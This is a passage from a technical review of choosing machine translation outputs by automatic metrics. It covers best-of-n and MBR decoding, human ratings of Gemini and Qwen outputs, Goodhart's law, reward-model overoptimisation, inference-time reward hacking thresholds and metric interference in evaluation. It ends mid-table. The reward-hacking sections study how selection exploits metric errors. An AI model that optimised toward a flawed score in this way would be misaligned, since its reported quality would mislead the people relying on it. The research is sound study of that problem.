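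Giving the metric the source helps only partly. The next version of MetricX, described in *MetricX-24* (2024), added the source to its reference-based input. But XCOMET-XXL already received the source, and it selected the same mistranslation. In *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026) measured how much such metrics rely on each input. For 6,902 good translations, they replaced either the source or the reference with one from an unrelated example.

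| Metric | Original score | Wrong source | Wrong reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| MetricX-24-Hybrid-XL (lower is better) | 3.2 | 12.5 | 15.6 |

COMET's score fell ten times as much when the reference was wrong as when the source was wrong. XCOMET-XXL's fell 1.5 times as much, so it makes real use of the source but still depends more on the reference, which in MBR decoding is another machine output. The wrong sources in the test were completely unrelated, and a metric can score those lower and still not penalize the change from "not yet" to "not in stock".

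The outputs chosen by MetricX-QE had more accuracy errors overall than those chosen by MetricX, even though QE metrics see the source and use no pseudo-references. This suggests that not seeing the source and relying on pseudo-references are not the main problems.

### Did the older gains come from fluency?

Selection by a single metric had worked with older generators but failed with Gemini. Kovacs and colleagues hypothesize that metrics had improved translations mainly by choosing more fluent and better-styled ones. Modern language models are already fluent, so little of that benefit would be left, and the metric's mistakes would now outweigh it. They did not repeat the experiment with a weaker generator to test this.

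They divided the error scores by type. "Other" covers style, terminology and local conventions. The figures are averages over all six language pairs.

| Output | Accuracy | Fluency | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 1.52 |
| MetricX | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.59 |
| MetricX-QE | 1.06 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 1.77 |
| Human reference | 0.94 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 1.80 |

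Fluency errors made up less than a fifth of the greedy output's score, so reducing them could improve it only a little. Choosing with MetricX reduced errors in style, terminology and conventions, but accuracy errors rose by more. This trade-off was clearest for Chinese–English, where fluency errors fell from 0.42 to 0.28 and other errors from 0.42 to 0.30, while accuracy errors rose from 1.72 to 2.57. But for the African and Indian languages, single-metric selection usually made fluency slightly worse.

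The older English–German results with BLEURT support only part of the hypothesis. Unsuitable terms and awkward phrasing accounted for about three quarters of the reduction in major errors across the four categories described earlier. But mistranslations and omissions also fell, from 88 to 65 in total, so a loss of fluency gains can't fully explain why selection later made accuracy worse. Perhaps weaker generators made cruder accuracy errors, which a metric could detect more easily than a plausible but inaccurate statement about stock.

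The choice of metric may also have mattered. The older successes used BLEURT, but Kovacs and colleagues did not have people rate the outputs BLEURT would choose from the Gemini samples. They instead checked how well each metric's scores agreed with the ratings they had, and concluded that another metric would probably not have done much better. That check is weak evidence against BLEURT. BLEURT with pseudo-references agreed with the raters more closely than MetricX did for German, Hausa and Hindi, and less closely for the other three language pairs. The comparison also puts MetricX at a disadvantage, because the rated outputs included ones that MetricX had chosen and so probably scored too highly.

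Unfamiliar kinds of text don't seem to explain the failure. The WMT texts included social media posts and speech transcripts, which are rare in the metrics' training data. Yet on English–German news, choosing by any of the five single metrics gave higher error scores than greedy decoding (3.47 for MetricX against 1.95 for greedy decoding). On speech transcripts, three of the five gave lower error scores than greedy decoding.

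A later human evaluation looks more favourable to single metrics. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (Tan, Mitani and colleagues, 2025) used CometKiwi-22 to choose the best of 1,024 samples from five sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open language models. Four bilingual annotators rated English–Japanese translations of 50 segments per model using ESA, where higher scores are better.

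| Model size (parameters) | One random sample | Best of 1,024 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.71 | 62.24 | 16.5 |
| 7 billion | 44.66 | 67.42 | 22.8 |
| 14 billion | 60.22 | 69.84 | 9.6 |
| 32 billion | 67.14 | 73.02 | 5.9 |
| 72 billion | 69.42 | 74.58 | 5.2 |

Selection raised the score at every model size, and the largest model's chosen translations scored 73.49, slightly above the human reference. Stronger models gained much less. The formula $\rho\,\sigma\,M(n)$ predicts this if a stronger model's samples differ less in quality or if the metric is worse at ranking them.

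These results are compatible with the Gemini experiment because Tan and colleagues compared selection with one random sample, drawn without lowering the temperature, while Kovacs and colleagues compared it with greedy decoding. A random sample is often worse than greedy output, so some or all of the 5.2 points might disappear against greedy decoding. The gain for the largest model is also uncertain because it was measured on only 50 segments in one language pair.

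There is even less evidence for the newest generators. In 2026, Wu and colleagues used their pairwise judge, rather than a single QE metric, to choose among WMT translations by GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They reported no human ratings comparing the chosen translations with each generator's ordinary output.

### Averaging the ranks of several metrics

Kovacs and colleagues found that the same Gemini samples could yield better translations if several metrics shared the decision. The simplest of their methods is rank averaging. Each of $K$ metrics ranks all 128 candidates from 0 (best) to 127 (worst), and the method returns the candidate with the lowest average rank:

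$$\hat{y}=\arg\min_{i}\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\operatorname{rank}_k(y_i)$$

Reference-based metrics score the candidates as in ordinary MBR decoding. Because metrics have different scales, the one with the widest spread would dominate an average of raw scores, and using ranks avoids this.

Suppose three metrics rank candidate A at 0, 50 and 70, and candidate B at 6, 9 and 12. The first metric ranks A best, but A's average rank is 40, while B's is 9. Choosing by average rank therefore rejects a candidate that one metric badly overrates, unless the others also rank it highly.

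The researchers also tried a two-step variant, in which a QE metric shortlists the 32 best candidates and MBR decoding with other metrics then chooses among them. This requires much less computation. If the shortlisted candidates also serve as the pseudo-references, each reference-based metric needs about 1,000 comparisons instead of about 16,000.

Raters judged both methods on the same six language pairs. An asterisk again marks a significant difference from greedy decoding.

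| Method | Accuracy | Fluency | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 1.52 |
| Rank average, with overlap metrics | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 1.27* |
| Rank average, without overlap metrics | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 1.28* |
| MetricX-QE filter, then MetricX | 0.95 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 1.53 |
| QE filter, then several metrics | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 1.27* |

Rank averaging lowered the error score by 16% compared with greedy decoding. Errors in style, terminology and conventions fell by 0.15 points, about as much as with MetricX alone. Accuracy errors, which rose with MetricX alone, fell by 0.10 points. None of the improvement came from fluency. A strong generator's samples therefore still contained better translations than its greedy output, but choosing by a single metric had not selected them.

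The two-step results suggest that the improvement came from using a variety of metrics. Filtering with MetricX-QE and then choosing with MetricX, a closely related metric, was no better than greedy decoding. Filtering with QE metrics and then choosing with MetricX, COMET-22, BLEURT and YiSi together did as well as the full rank average. For African and Indian languages, the second method also used the specialised metrics.

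The evidence is weaker for individual language pairs. The rank average with overlap metrics had a lower error score than greedy decoding for all six pairs, but the difference was significant only for Swahili and Malayalam. The two-step method with several metrics was significantly better for German, Hindi and Malayalam.

Kovacs and colleagues suggest that averaging works because different metrics overrate different bad translations. For the sentence about the seller, the rank average selected a translation with "not yet", in which the rater found only two points of fluency errors. Averaging does not protect against a fault that most of the metrics share.

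The successful rank average included four weak metrics: BLEU, chrF, chrF++ and TER, which counts the edits needed to turn a candidate into the reference. With pseudo-references, chrF correlated only weakly with the human ratings (Kendall's $\tau$ was 0.09 for Chinese–English and 0.05 for English–German). Leaving out all four metrics changed the overall error score by just 0.01 points.

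## Why can choosing from more candidates make the output worse?

In best-of-$n$, the winner's expected metric score never falls as the pool grows, but its true quality can rise, level off or drop. Kovacs and colleagues were choosing from 128 samples when single metrics failed to improve on Gemini's greedy output, and Freitag and colleagues were choosing from 1,000 when COMET-QE picked translations that had nothing to do with the source. Smaller pools might have done less harm in both cases.

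### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the adage that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart made the original observation in 1975 while working on monetary policy. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, reports his observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody relies on it for control.

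In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways this happens. The descriptions below follow the summary in *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020). The last column covers best-of-$n$ with a fixed generator.

| Variant | What goes wrong | Can selection alone cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The metric differs from the goal, so a high score is partly error | Yes, with any imperfect metric |
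| Extremal | At extreme scores, the metric relates to the goal differently | Yes, and more easily with a large pool |
| Causal | The metric accompanies the goal without causing it, so changing one does not change the other | Not in its pure form |
| Adversarial | Somebody games the metric | No, unless the candidates already exploit it |

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, illustrate the causal variant with answer length. Suppose informative answers tend to be both longer and better. Telling the generator to write more may then produce padding. Picking the longest of ten ordinary samples doesn't change how the generator writes, so the longest is still more likely to be informative, provided that length and informativeness are correlated among answers to the same prompt. Gao and colleagues think selection can still produce the causal variant,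 but they expect it to look much like the regressional one.

Random samples from a fixed generator don't depend on the metric, which rules out most gaming. But if the generator's developers trained it on the same metric or a similar one, its ordinary samples may include text that the metric overrates, as Kanojia and colleagues suspected of some specialised translation models.

### A smaller gain or a real reversal

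The regressional variant makes the gain smaller than it looks, but it doesn't necessarily make the output worse. In the normal model behind the formula $\rho\,\sigma\,M(n)$, the winner's metric score overstates its quality. But as long as $\rho$ is positive, a higher score means higher expected quality, so adding candidates still improves the expected quality of the winner.

With more candidates, the selected output tends to have a higher metric score. Its expected quality can fall only if, over some range of scores, higher-scoring outputs are worse on average. This can happen even when the metric correlates well with quality overall, because very few ordinary outputs may score in that range.

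*Embedded Agency* calls the regressional variant the easiest to beat. The developer uses Bayes' rule to replace each score with the expected quality of outputs with that score. If expected quality always rises with the score, best-of-$n$ still picks the same output, and the correction only makes the estimate of its quality more accurate. If expected quality falls at the highest scores, the correction changes the ranking and prevents extra candidates from making the output worse. But the developer then has to know how good the highest-scoring outputs are, and ordinary evaluation data contain few of them.

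### Three possible outputs

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives a small example of a metric that looks reliable until a developer optimises it hard. In the example, a generator can produce only three outputs for a prompt.

| Output | Probability | True quality | Metric score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
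| Bad | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The metric combines true quality with a spurious feature, and the bad output scores extremely high on that feature. The metric's correlation with quality is still 0.88 over the generator's ordinary outputs, far higher than metrics achieved on real translations of the same source.

Gans uses the example to study training a generator on the metric, but the same numbers show what happens in best-of-$n$. The bad output wins whenever it is in the pool. Otherwise the good one wins, unless all the candidates are mediocre. Expected quality is therefore

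$$0.4+0.5\times0.98^n-0.3\times0.49^n$$

| Candidates $n$ | Chance that the pool contains the bad output | Expected quality | Expected metric score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.743 | 0.552 |
| 2 | 4% | 0.808 | 0.587 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.844 | 0.613 |
| 8 | 15% | 0.824 | 0.623 |
| 16 | 28% | 0.762 | 0.626 |
| 64 | 73% | 0.537 | 0.635 |

The first few candidates help because they make the pool likely to contain the good output. By $n=4$ the pool almost certainly contains it, and each further candidate mainly increases the chance of drawing the bad one. From $n=19$ onward, choosing with the metric is worse than picking at random. The metric score keeps rising as the pool grows, so a developer who watched only that score would keep adding candidates.

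Even if the bad output is rarer, quality still eventually falls, but it takes more candidates. If the bad output's probability were 0.1% instead of 2%, with the other two outputs splitting the rest equally, quality would peak at nine candidates and fall below that of a random pick at 358.

### Heavy-tailed errors

In Gans's example, the metric specifically overrates a bad output. Errors unrelated to quality can also make the chosen output worse if very large ones are common enough. Under a normal distribution, an error more than five standard deviations above the mean occurs about once in 3.5 million draws. Extreme values are much more common in a heavy-tailed distribution. In a standard example, Student's $t$ distribution with three degrees of freedom, such an error occurs about once in 600 draws.

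El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the effect of strong optimisation depends critically on the tail of the distribution of the gap between the metric and the true goal. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where optimising the metric too far is useless for the goal, from a strong one, where it is harmful.

Rare but large scoring errors can make choosing from a larger pool worse, as a hypothetical metric shows. It gives 99% of candidates scores that match their quality exactly, but gives the other 1%, chosen without regard to quality, enormous scores. If the pool contains any of these outliers, the metric selects one, which is on average no better than a random pick. The expected gain over a random pick is therefore $M(n) \times 0.99^n$, where $M(n)$ is the gain from a perfect metric with $n$ candidates, in standard deviations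 of quality, and $0.99^n$ is the chance that the pool contains no outliers. This gain is 1.31 with eight candidates, 1.50 with 32, 0.72 with 128 and almost zero with 1,000.

Although the gain returns to zero, best-of-$n$ can't do worse on average than a random pick as long as the errors are independent of quality, because higher quality never lowers a candidate's chance of winning. It can do worse only if the errors favour bad outputs, as in Gans's example and probably in real metrics that give high scores to fluent mistranslations. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) sets out a theory that does not assume independence.

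Squeezing the scores into a fixed range, such as 0 to 1, doesn't help either, because best-of-$n$ uses only the ranking and the outliers still rank highest.

### The gold-model experiment

Measuring a reversal with human raters is expensive because it takes many ratings at many pool sizes. In 2022, Gao and colleagues instead used a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as true quality. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers to ordinary instructions, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those comparisons. They used each proxy to choose among answers from a 1.2-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, and recorded both the proxy's score and the gold model's score for the chosen answers.

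They measured the strength of selection by how far it shifts the distribution of outputs. Let $w$ be a candidate's percentile, the share of the generator's outputs that the metric scores lower. The winner lies below $w$ only if all $n$ candidates do, which has probability $w^n$, so the winner's percentile has density $nw^{n-1}$. An ordinary output's percentile has density 1. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two distributions, is then

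$$K(n)=\int_0^1 nw^{n-1}\log\left(nw^{n-1}\right)dw=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

It is 0 for one candidate, 1.2 for eight, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000. With $d=\sqrt{K(n)}$, the average gold score of the chosen answers, measured from that of a random pick, closely followed

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. The researchers settled on this formula using pools of up to 1,000 and then tested it on pools of up to 60,000, where it predicted the scores well.

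The normal model predicts growth like the $\alpha d$ term, since $d$ and $M(n)$ both grow roughly like the square root of $\log n$. Gao and colleagues attribute the fact that $\alpha$ is smaller than the proxy's own slope to the regressional variant. They attribute the decline, and so most of $\beta$, to the extremal variant, in which selection moves the answers away from those the proxy was trained on and its scores become less accurate.

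The decline can be very slow, depending on where the peak lies. The formula peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to the level of a random pick at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. If the peak comes at 1,000 candidates, a pool of 60,000 still keeps 91% of the best gain. If it comes at 16, a pool of 1,000 keeps only 37%, and selection becomes worse than a random pick beyond about 4,200 candidates.

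Larger proxies did better. Both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters, and $\beta$ shrank, which Gao and colleagues interpreted as a sign that larger proxies are more robust. More training data also raised the gold score and reduced its decline, but the coefficients did not change in a simple, predictable way. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training four times on the same comparisons changed nothing, but using four times as many comparisons made a substantial difference.

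A stronger generator, with six billion parameters, gained less from selection, but its output quality peaked at nearly the same number of candidates, though the researchers tried only two generator sizes.

These results rely on the gold model's scores, not on human judgments. The gold model imitated human raters imperfectly, and it shared its architecture with the proxies, so some of their errors may have been the same. People might have seen quality start to decline earlier.

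### How much selection the training data supports

The missing rule for data came four years later. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, found that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log C,\;K\}}$$

where $C$ is the number of comparisons used to train the metric and $K$ is the divergence that the developer allows. Whichever of the two is smaller sets the limit.

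The theory behind the rule treats outputs as independent draws from a normal distribution of quality with standard deviation $\sigma$. $C$ comparisons involve at most $2C$ outputs and give no information about any others. A metric that learns from them can at best identify the best of those $2C$ outputs, which caps the gain at about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(2C)}$. A separate argument caps the gain at $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ for any metric. Aouad and colleagues constructed a case that comes within a constant factor of the combined limit. The theory is too pessimistic about neural networks, which do generalize to outputs they have never seen. It allows for such generalization only by letting the same output be a possible answer to several prompts.

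Their experiment updated the gold-model design. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied up to 300,000 comparisons, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The researchers drew 8,192 answers for each of 128 new prompts and found the pool size at which the average gold score peaked. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log C}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak as the data grew, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{C}$ and 57.1% for $C$. The exact form remains uncertain for that proxy because $\log C$ explained almost as much, at 99.0%, and did slightly better when the labels were noisy. For the larger proxies, $\sqrt{\log C}$ fitted better.

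Additional data therefore helps less and less. In the idealised theory, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only about 40%. The theory also suggests that a developer with more data can safely use a larger pool of candidates, with a size that grows in proportion to something between the square root of the number of comparisons and the number itself.

The new rule concerns the height of the peak, and the older curve still describes what follows. By itself, the new rule predicts that quality levels off. Its proof uses an ideal metric that scores each output at its expected quality given all the comparisons. The chosen output's expected score then equals its expected quality, so the two rise together. Limited data alone therefore need not make quality fall as candidates are added. Quality can fall when a metric scores some outputs higher than its data justify, which ordinary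 training isn't guaranteed to prevent.

### The threshold and how to find it

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, asked what shapes the quality curve can take. If $q(w)$ is the average quality of outputs at metric percentile $w$, the expected quality of the winner is

$$f(n)=\int_0^1 q(w)\,nw^{n-1}\,dw$$

Under their theorem, this curve either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. The theorem covers any selection method with an adjustable strength $\theta$ that meets two conditions. First, as $\theta$ rises, the probability of a higher-scoring output must grow relative to that of a lower-scoring one. Second, the rate at which the logarithm of an output's probability changes with $\theta$ must increase with the output's score. Best-of-$n$ meets both conditions, with the number of candidates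 as its strength. The theorem also requires true quality to be bounded, as it is on any finite rating scale.

Khalaf and colleagues derive four possible shapes from how quality changes at the two ends of the metric's ranking.

| As the metric score rises, quality at the bottom | As the metric score rises, quality at the top | Effect of stronger selection |
|---|---|---|
| rises | rises | steady improvement |
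| rises | falls | improvement, then decline ("reward hacking") |
| falls | rises | decline, then improvement ("reward grokking") |
| falls | falls | immediate decline |

Gans's three outputs belong in the second row. In order of metric score, their quality rises from 0.6 to 0.9 and then falls to 0.4.

However, the theorem as stated is too broad. Suppose quality is 1 for outputs between the 50th and 90th percentiles of metric score and for the top 0.1%, and 0 for all others. Expected quality is then 0.40 for one candidate, 0.61 for three, 0.05 for 45 and 0.63 for 1,000, so it changes direction twice. The proof applies a result about a fixed function to one that changes with the strength of selection. For best-of-$n$, the conclusion holds if average quality changes direction at most once as the metric score rises. This is plausible for a metric with one dominant fault at the top of its range,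 but developers can't assume it.

In the case of reward hacking, Khalaf and colleagues call the peak the hacking threshold. For best-of-$n$ it is the value of $n$ that solves

$$\int_0^1 q(w)\,(1+n\ln w)\,w^{n-1}\,dw=0$$

The factor $1+n\ln w$ is positive only above the percentile $e^{-1/n}$, so a slightly larger pool shifts probability from outputs below that percentile to outputs above it. About the top 10% of outputs are above it at $n=10$, and about the top 1% at $n=100$. Enlarging the pool helps as long as the outputs above the percentile are better, on a suitably weighted average, than those below. The equation's solution can also be below $n=1$, in which case a random pick is best.

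Their tuning method, HedgeTune, estimates this threshold from a sample of outputs that have both a metric score and a trusted quality score. It converts the metric scores to percentiles, estimates the integral, searches for the value of $n$ at which the integral is zero, and rounds that value to a whole number. The developer does this once and then uses that pool size. HedgeTune can also tune the strength of softer selection rules.

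Khalaf and colleagues first tested a tuned, softer selection rule on 60,000 responses to a single prompt, after deliberately reversing the metric's ranking of the top few percent. Even when they reversed only the top 5%, the softer rule scored about 10% higher than plain best-of-$n$ once the pool reached about 50 candidates. They then trained proxies with 44 million parameters on a gold model's preferences, with a quarter of the labels wrong in some runs, and applied them to 800 prompts with 12,600 responses each. Where the gold score rose and then fell as selection became stronger, tuning found the peak. With some proxies the gold score fell from the start, and the best policy was not to select at all.

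The hard part is getting the trusted scores. If the threshold is near 100, the outcome depends on the top 1% of outputs, and 1,000 randomly chosen human ratings would include only about ten of those. A developer could use more of the ratings on high-scoring outputs. Khalaf and colleagues suggest using a stronger but more expensive model as the judge, but that model's faults would then affect the tuning.

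### Have people seen a reversal in translation?

Human ratings have not yet shown translation quality rising and then falling as the pool of candidates grows. The failures with COMET-QE and with Gemini were each observed at a single pool size, so it is unclear whether a smaller pool would have done better.

The closest evidence from human ratings comes from a test in which Freitag, Ghorbani and Fernandes raised the sampling temperature, which makes the pool of candidates more varied but not larger. The metric's scores and the human ratings diverged as the candidates became less typical, as the extremal variant of Goodhart's law predicts.

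Tan and colleagues varied the pool size, but their English–Japanese ratings cover only the smallest and largest pools, with 1 and 1,024 candidates. Quality may have peaked somewhere in between, but at 1,024 it was still better than that of a random sample.

Their automatic scores cover the sizes in between but disagree with each other. Over six pairs of well-resourced languages, scores on the learned metrics kept rising up to 1,024 candidates, while BLEU and chrF++ peaked at around 16 to 32 and then declined slightly. With the seven-billion-parameter generator on English–Chinese, BLEU was 35.2 for one candidate, 35.8 for eight and 35.4 for 1,024. The drop is weak evidence of worse translations because it is small and these overlap metrics penalise unusual wording. BLEU and chrF++ also never scored a small model's chosen outputs above a larger model's single samples, though the Japanese raters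 often did.

The results for English–Icelandic look more like a true reversal. As the pool grew, BLEU and chrF++ fell considerably for every generator except the largest, while the learned metrics kept rising. Tan and colleagues trace one sentence, about the oversight of jails, through pools of increasing size. With a single candidate, the output was garbled Icelandic with a CometKiwi-22 score of 0.30. The output chosen from 256 candidates scored 0.41 and contained a long stretch of Chinese. The one chosen from 1,024 scored 0.80 and was a fluent translation almost entirely in Chinese.

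Like Gans's bad output, that candidate was too rare to appear in most small pools but won easily once a pool contained it. But the Icelandic candidates were gibberish, so the reader lost little when the Chinese one replaced them, and nobody rated the Icelandic results. Tan and colleagues planned to collect human ratings for English–Japanese at the intermediate pool sizes, which could show whether human-judged quality rises and then falls as the pool grows.

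## Can a different metric show whether the chosen outputs are better?

Researchers who choose outputs with one metric usually evaluate them with another, because selection inflates the first metric's score. The second metric is a fair check only if its errors are unrelated to the first's. In the Icelandic test by Tan and colleagues, the errors were evidently related, because scores on other learned metrics kept rising even though CometKiwi-22 had chosen some Chinese text.

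### When two metrics share an error

Let $V_i$ be the true quality of candidate $i$, $U_i$ its score on the metric used for choosing, and $W_i$ its score on the metric used for evaluation:

$$U_i=V_i+S_i+A_i,\qquad W_i=V_i+S_i+B_i$$

$S_i$ is an error that both metrics make, such as extra points for smooth wording. $A_i$ affects only the choosing metric and $B_i$ only the evaluation metric. Suppose that all four parts are independent and normal, and that $V$, $S$ and $A$ have standard deviations $\sigma$, $\tau$ and $\alpha$. Choosing the best of $n$ candidates by $U$ then has these expected effects, compared with a random pick:

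$$\text{gain in quality}=\frac{\sigma^2}{s}M(n),\qquad \text{gain in }W=\frac{\sigma^2+\tau^2}{s}M(n)$$

Here $s=\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2+\alpha^2}$, and $M(n)$ is again the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal variables. The error $B$ adds nothing on average because the choice did not depend on it, but the shared error raises the evaluation score. If all the candidates are equally good, $\sigma$ is zero and quality cannot change, yet the score still rises by $\tau^2M(n)/s$.

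If quality and each kind of error have a standard deviation of 5 points and the pool has eight candidates, the choosing metric's score rises by 12.3 points and the evaluation metric's by 8.2, but quality rises by only 4.1. A larger test set doesn't close this gap, because the shared error raises the evaluation metric's expected score on every sentence.

Two metrics can also err in opposite directions. A learned metric may score unusual wording too high, while an overlap metric such as chrF scores it too low. If we model this by replacing $+S_i$ with $-S_i$ in the formula for $W_i$, the gain in $W_i$ becomes $(\sigma^2-\tau^2)M(n)/s$. With the same numbers, that gain is zero, even though quality still rises by 4.1 points. A rise on a related metric therefore doesn't prove that quality improved, and quality may have improved even if chrF fell.

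### Direct and indirect interference

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, call this problem metric interference. It occurs when a metric has influenced a system's outputs and researchers then evaluate them with the same metric or a related one. Interference is direct when the system uses the metric to choose among finished outputs, as in MBR decoding. It is indirect when the metric influences the model's weights, for example when developers use it to filter training data or tune the model.

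The researchers expected direct interference to distort evaluation more than the other kind. To compare the two, they translated WMT 2023 test texts from English into German and Chinese, and from each of those languages into English.

For indirect interference, they fine-tuned a small language model, Gemma-2-2B, on 80,000 sentence pairs from a collection of 10 million. They picked the pairs at random or took those with the highest scores on one of three QE metrics. The training sets differed almost entirely from one metric to another. The table gives the English–Chinese results. Higher scores are better, except for MetricX.

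| Training data chosen by | chrF | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi | XCOMET-XL | MetricX-XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 24.36 | 76.78 | 59.71 | 67.79 | 70.19 | 3.78 |
| CometKiwi | 26.57 | 79.28 | 62.73 | 72.99 | 74.35 | 2.86 |
| XCOMET-XL | 26.13 | 77.51 | 59.05 | 68.54 | 75.27 | 2.97 |
| MetricX-XL | 24.04 | 78.74 | 61.87 | 72.08 | 74.85 | 2.66 |

Each filtered model scored best on the metric that had chosen its data, so the table can't show which filter is best. But filtering beat random choice on nearly all the metrics. Filtering with CometKiwi improved every score in all four directions, including chrF and BLEU, so the improvement is probably real.

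Training on data filtered with a metric did not always improve a model's score on that metric. For German–English, the model trained on data chosen with MetricX had a worse MetricX error score than the model trained on random data, 5.56 against 4.60. The metric affects translations only through what the model learns from the filtered data, and the model may not learn the features that improve the metric's score.

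To study direct interference, Pombal and colleagues drew 20 candidates per text from Tower-v2-7B, a language model specialised in translation, and ran MBR decoding with one metric at a time. These results are again for English–Chinese.

| Output | chrF | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi | XCOMET-XL | MetricX-XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 43.23 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 87.27 | 1.40 |
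| MBR, chrF | 43.45 | 87.15 | 72.78 | 81.16 | 86.76 | 1.42 |
| MBR, COMET | 39.75 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 87.95 | 1.30 |
| MBR, BLEURT | 38.91 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 87.61 | 1.29 |

This time the conclusion depends on the evaluation metric. Choosing with COMET improved the results on CometKiwi, XCOMET and MetricX, but made them slightly worse on BLEURT and much worse on chrF. Kovacs and colleagues had found similar disagreements between metrics on Gemini's translations. The disagreement between COMET and BLEURT appeared only for English–Chinese. In the other three directions, choosing with either one also raised the other's score. The conclusions were similar with a larger generator and pools of 50 candidates.

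### A third of the sentences

To find the source of the disagreement, Pombal and colleagues compared two ways of improving on Tower-v2-7B's greedy output. One used greedy output from a model ten times as large, which involved no metric. The other used COMET to choose among the small model's samples.

With the larger model, COMET and chrF agreed on whether the translation had improved for more than 70% of sentences. When COMET was used to choose the output, they agreed for about 63%. For roughly a third of the sentences, COMET's score rose while chrF's fell, and these sentences caused the disagreement in the averages. At the point where chrF showed no change, COMET still rose by almost two points on average. According to an estimate the researchers cite, a gain of that size without interference would mean that people preferred the higher-scoring system about 95% of the time.

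Choosing with BLEURT distorted COMET's scores in the same direction, though less. The two metrics' scores for individual translations had a correlation of 0.75. Some of that correlation reflects real quality, which any two useful metrics should detect, so a high correlation alone doesn't show how much error they share.

Comparing COMET with chrF can't show which is wrong, so the researchers repeated the analysis with human scores for English–Chinese translations from WMT 2024. They compared GPT-4, the system that people rated highest, with a 70-billion-parameter Tower-v2 that chose its outputs with COMET. They measured each one's lead over the same four systems, none of which had used COMET. Tower-v2's lead was again larger under COMET than its human scores justified. The two systems are different models, so some of the gap could come from other differences in how they translate, but this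 is still better evidence than a fall in chrF.

### Using a language model as the second metric

Interference remains when an LLM judge replaces a trained metric. Pombal and colleagues also ran MBR decoding for Chinese–English with Prometheus 2 and InstructScore, two language models trained to evaluate text. InstructScore's scores are negative, and those closer to zero are better.

| Output | chrF | COMET | Prometheus 2 | InstructScore |
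|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 49.80 | 81.58 | 3.54 | -6.07 |
| MBR, COMET | 48.87 | 82.32 | 3.58 | -5.83 |
| MBR, Prometheus 2 | 46.99 | 80.78 | 4.06 | -5.99 |
| MBR, InstructScore | 47.24 | 81.00 | 3.66 | -4.86 |

Each judge's score rose most when that judge chose the output, while COMET and chrF scores fell. Choosing with either judge also slightly raised the other's score. A developer who chose outputs with Prometheus 2 and evaluated them with InstructScore would therefore report an improvement, while one who evaluated them with COMET would report a decline. Nobody collected human ratings of these outputs, so they may be better in ways that COMET doesn't measure, or both judges may be wrong in the same way.

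### Correcting the inflated score

Pombal and colleagues proposed a correction called MintAdjust. It estimates what the interfering metric's score would have been without interference, using the scores of other metrics. It needs no human ratings. In the main test, the interfering metric was COMET, and the correction worked as follows:

1. Take translations from a system that didn't use COMET, in this case Tower-v2 with greedy decoding. Score each one with COMET and with chrF, CometKiwi, XCOMET-XL and MetricX-XL.
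2. For each language pair, train a regression model to predict a translation's COMET score from its four other scores. The researchers used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees (here 1,000).
3. Score the translations of every system under evaluation with the four other metrics, and put those scores into the regression model.
4. Use the predicted COMET score in place of the real one, and average it over the test set to rank the systems.

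The adjusted score is in effect a combination of the other metrics, weighted by how they normally relate to COMET. The regression model never receives the real COMET score of a chosen translation, so the adjusted score leaves out $A$, the error that only COMET makes. It can still contain $S$. Pombal and colleagues acknowledge that selection also inflates the other metrics' scores, but they expect a varied set of metrics to dilute each one's errors.

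They tested it on 11 language pairs from WMT 2024, where Tower-v2 had chosen its outputs with COMET. Automatic metrics ranked Tower-v2 first in every language pair, but human raters did not. The table gives soft pairwise accuracy, where 1 is a perfect match, for pairs of systems that include Tower-v2. The last column covers only its pairs with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| Evaluation metric | All pairings | Strongest systems only |
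|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.596 | 0.456 |
| CometKiwi | 0.822 | 0.648 |
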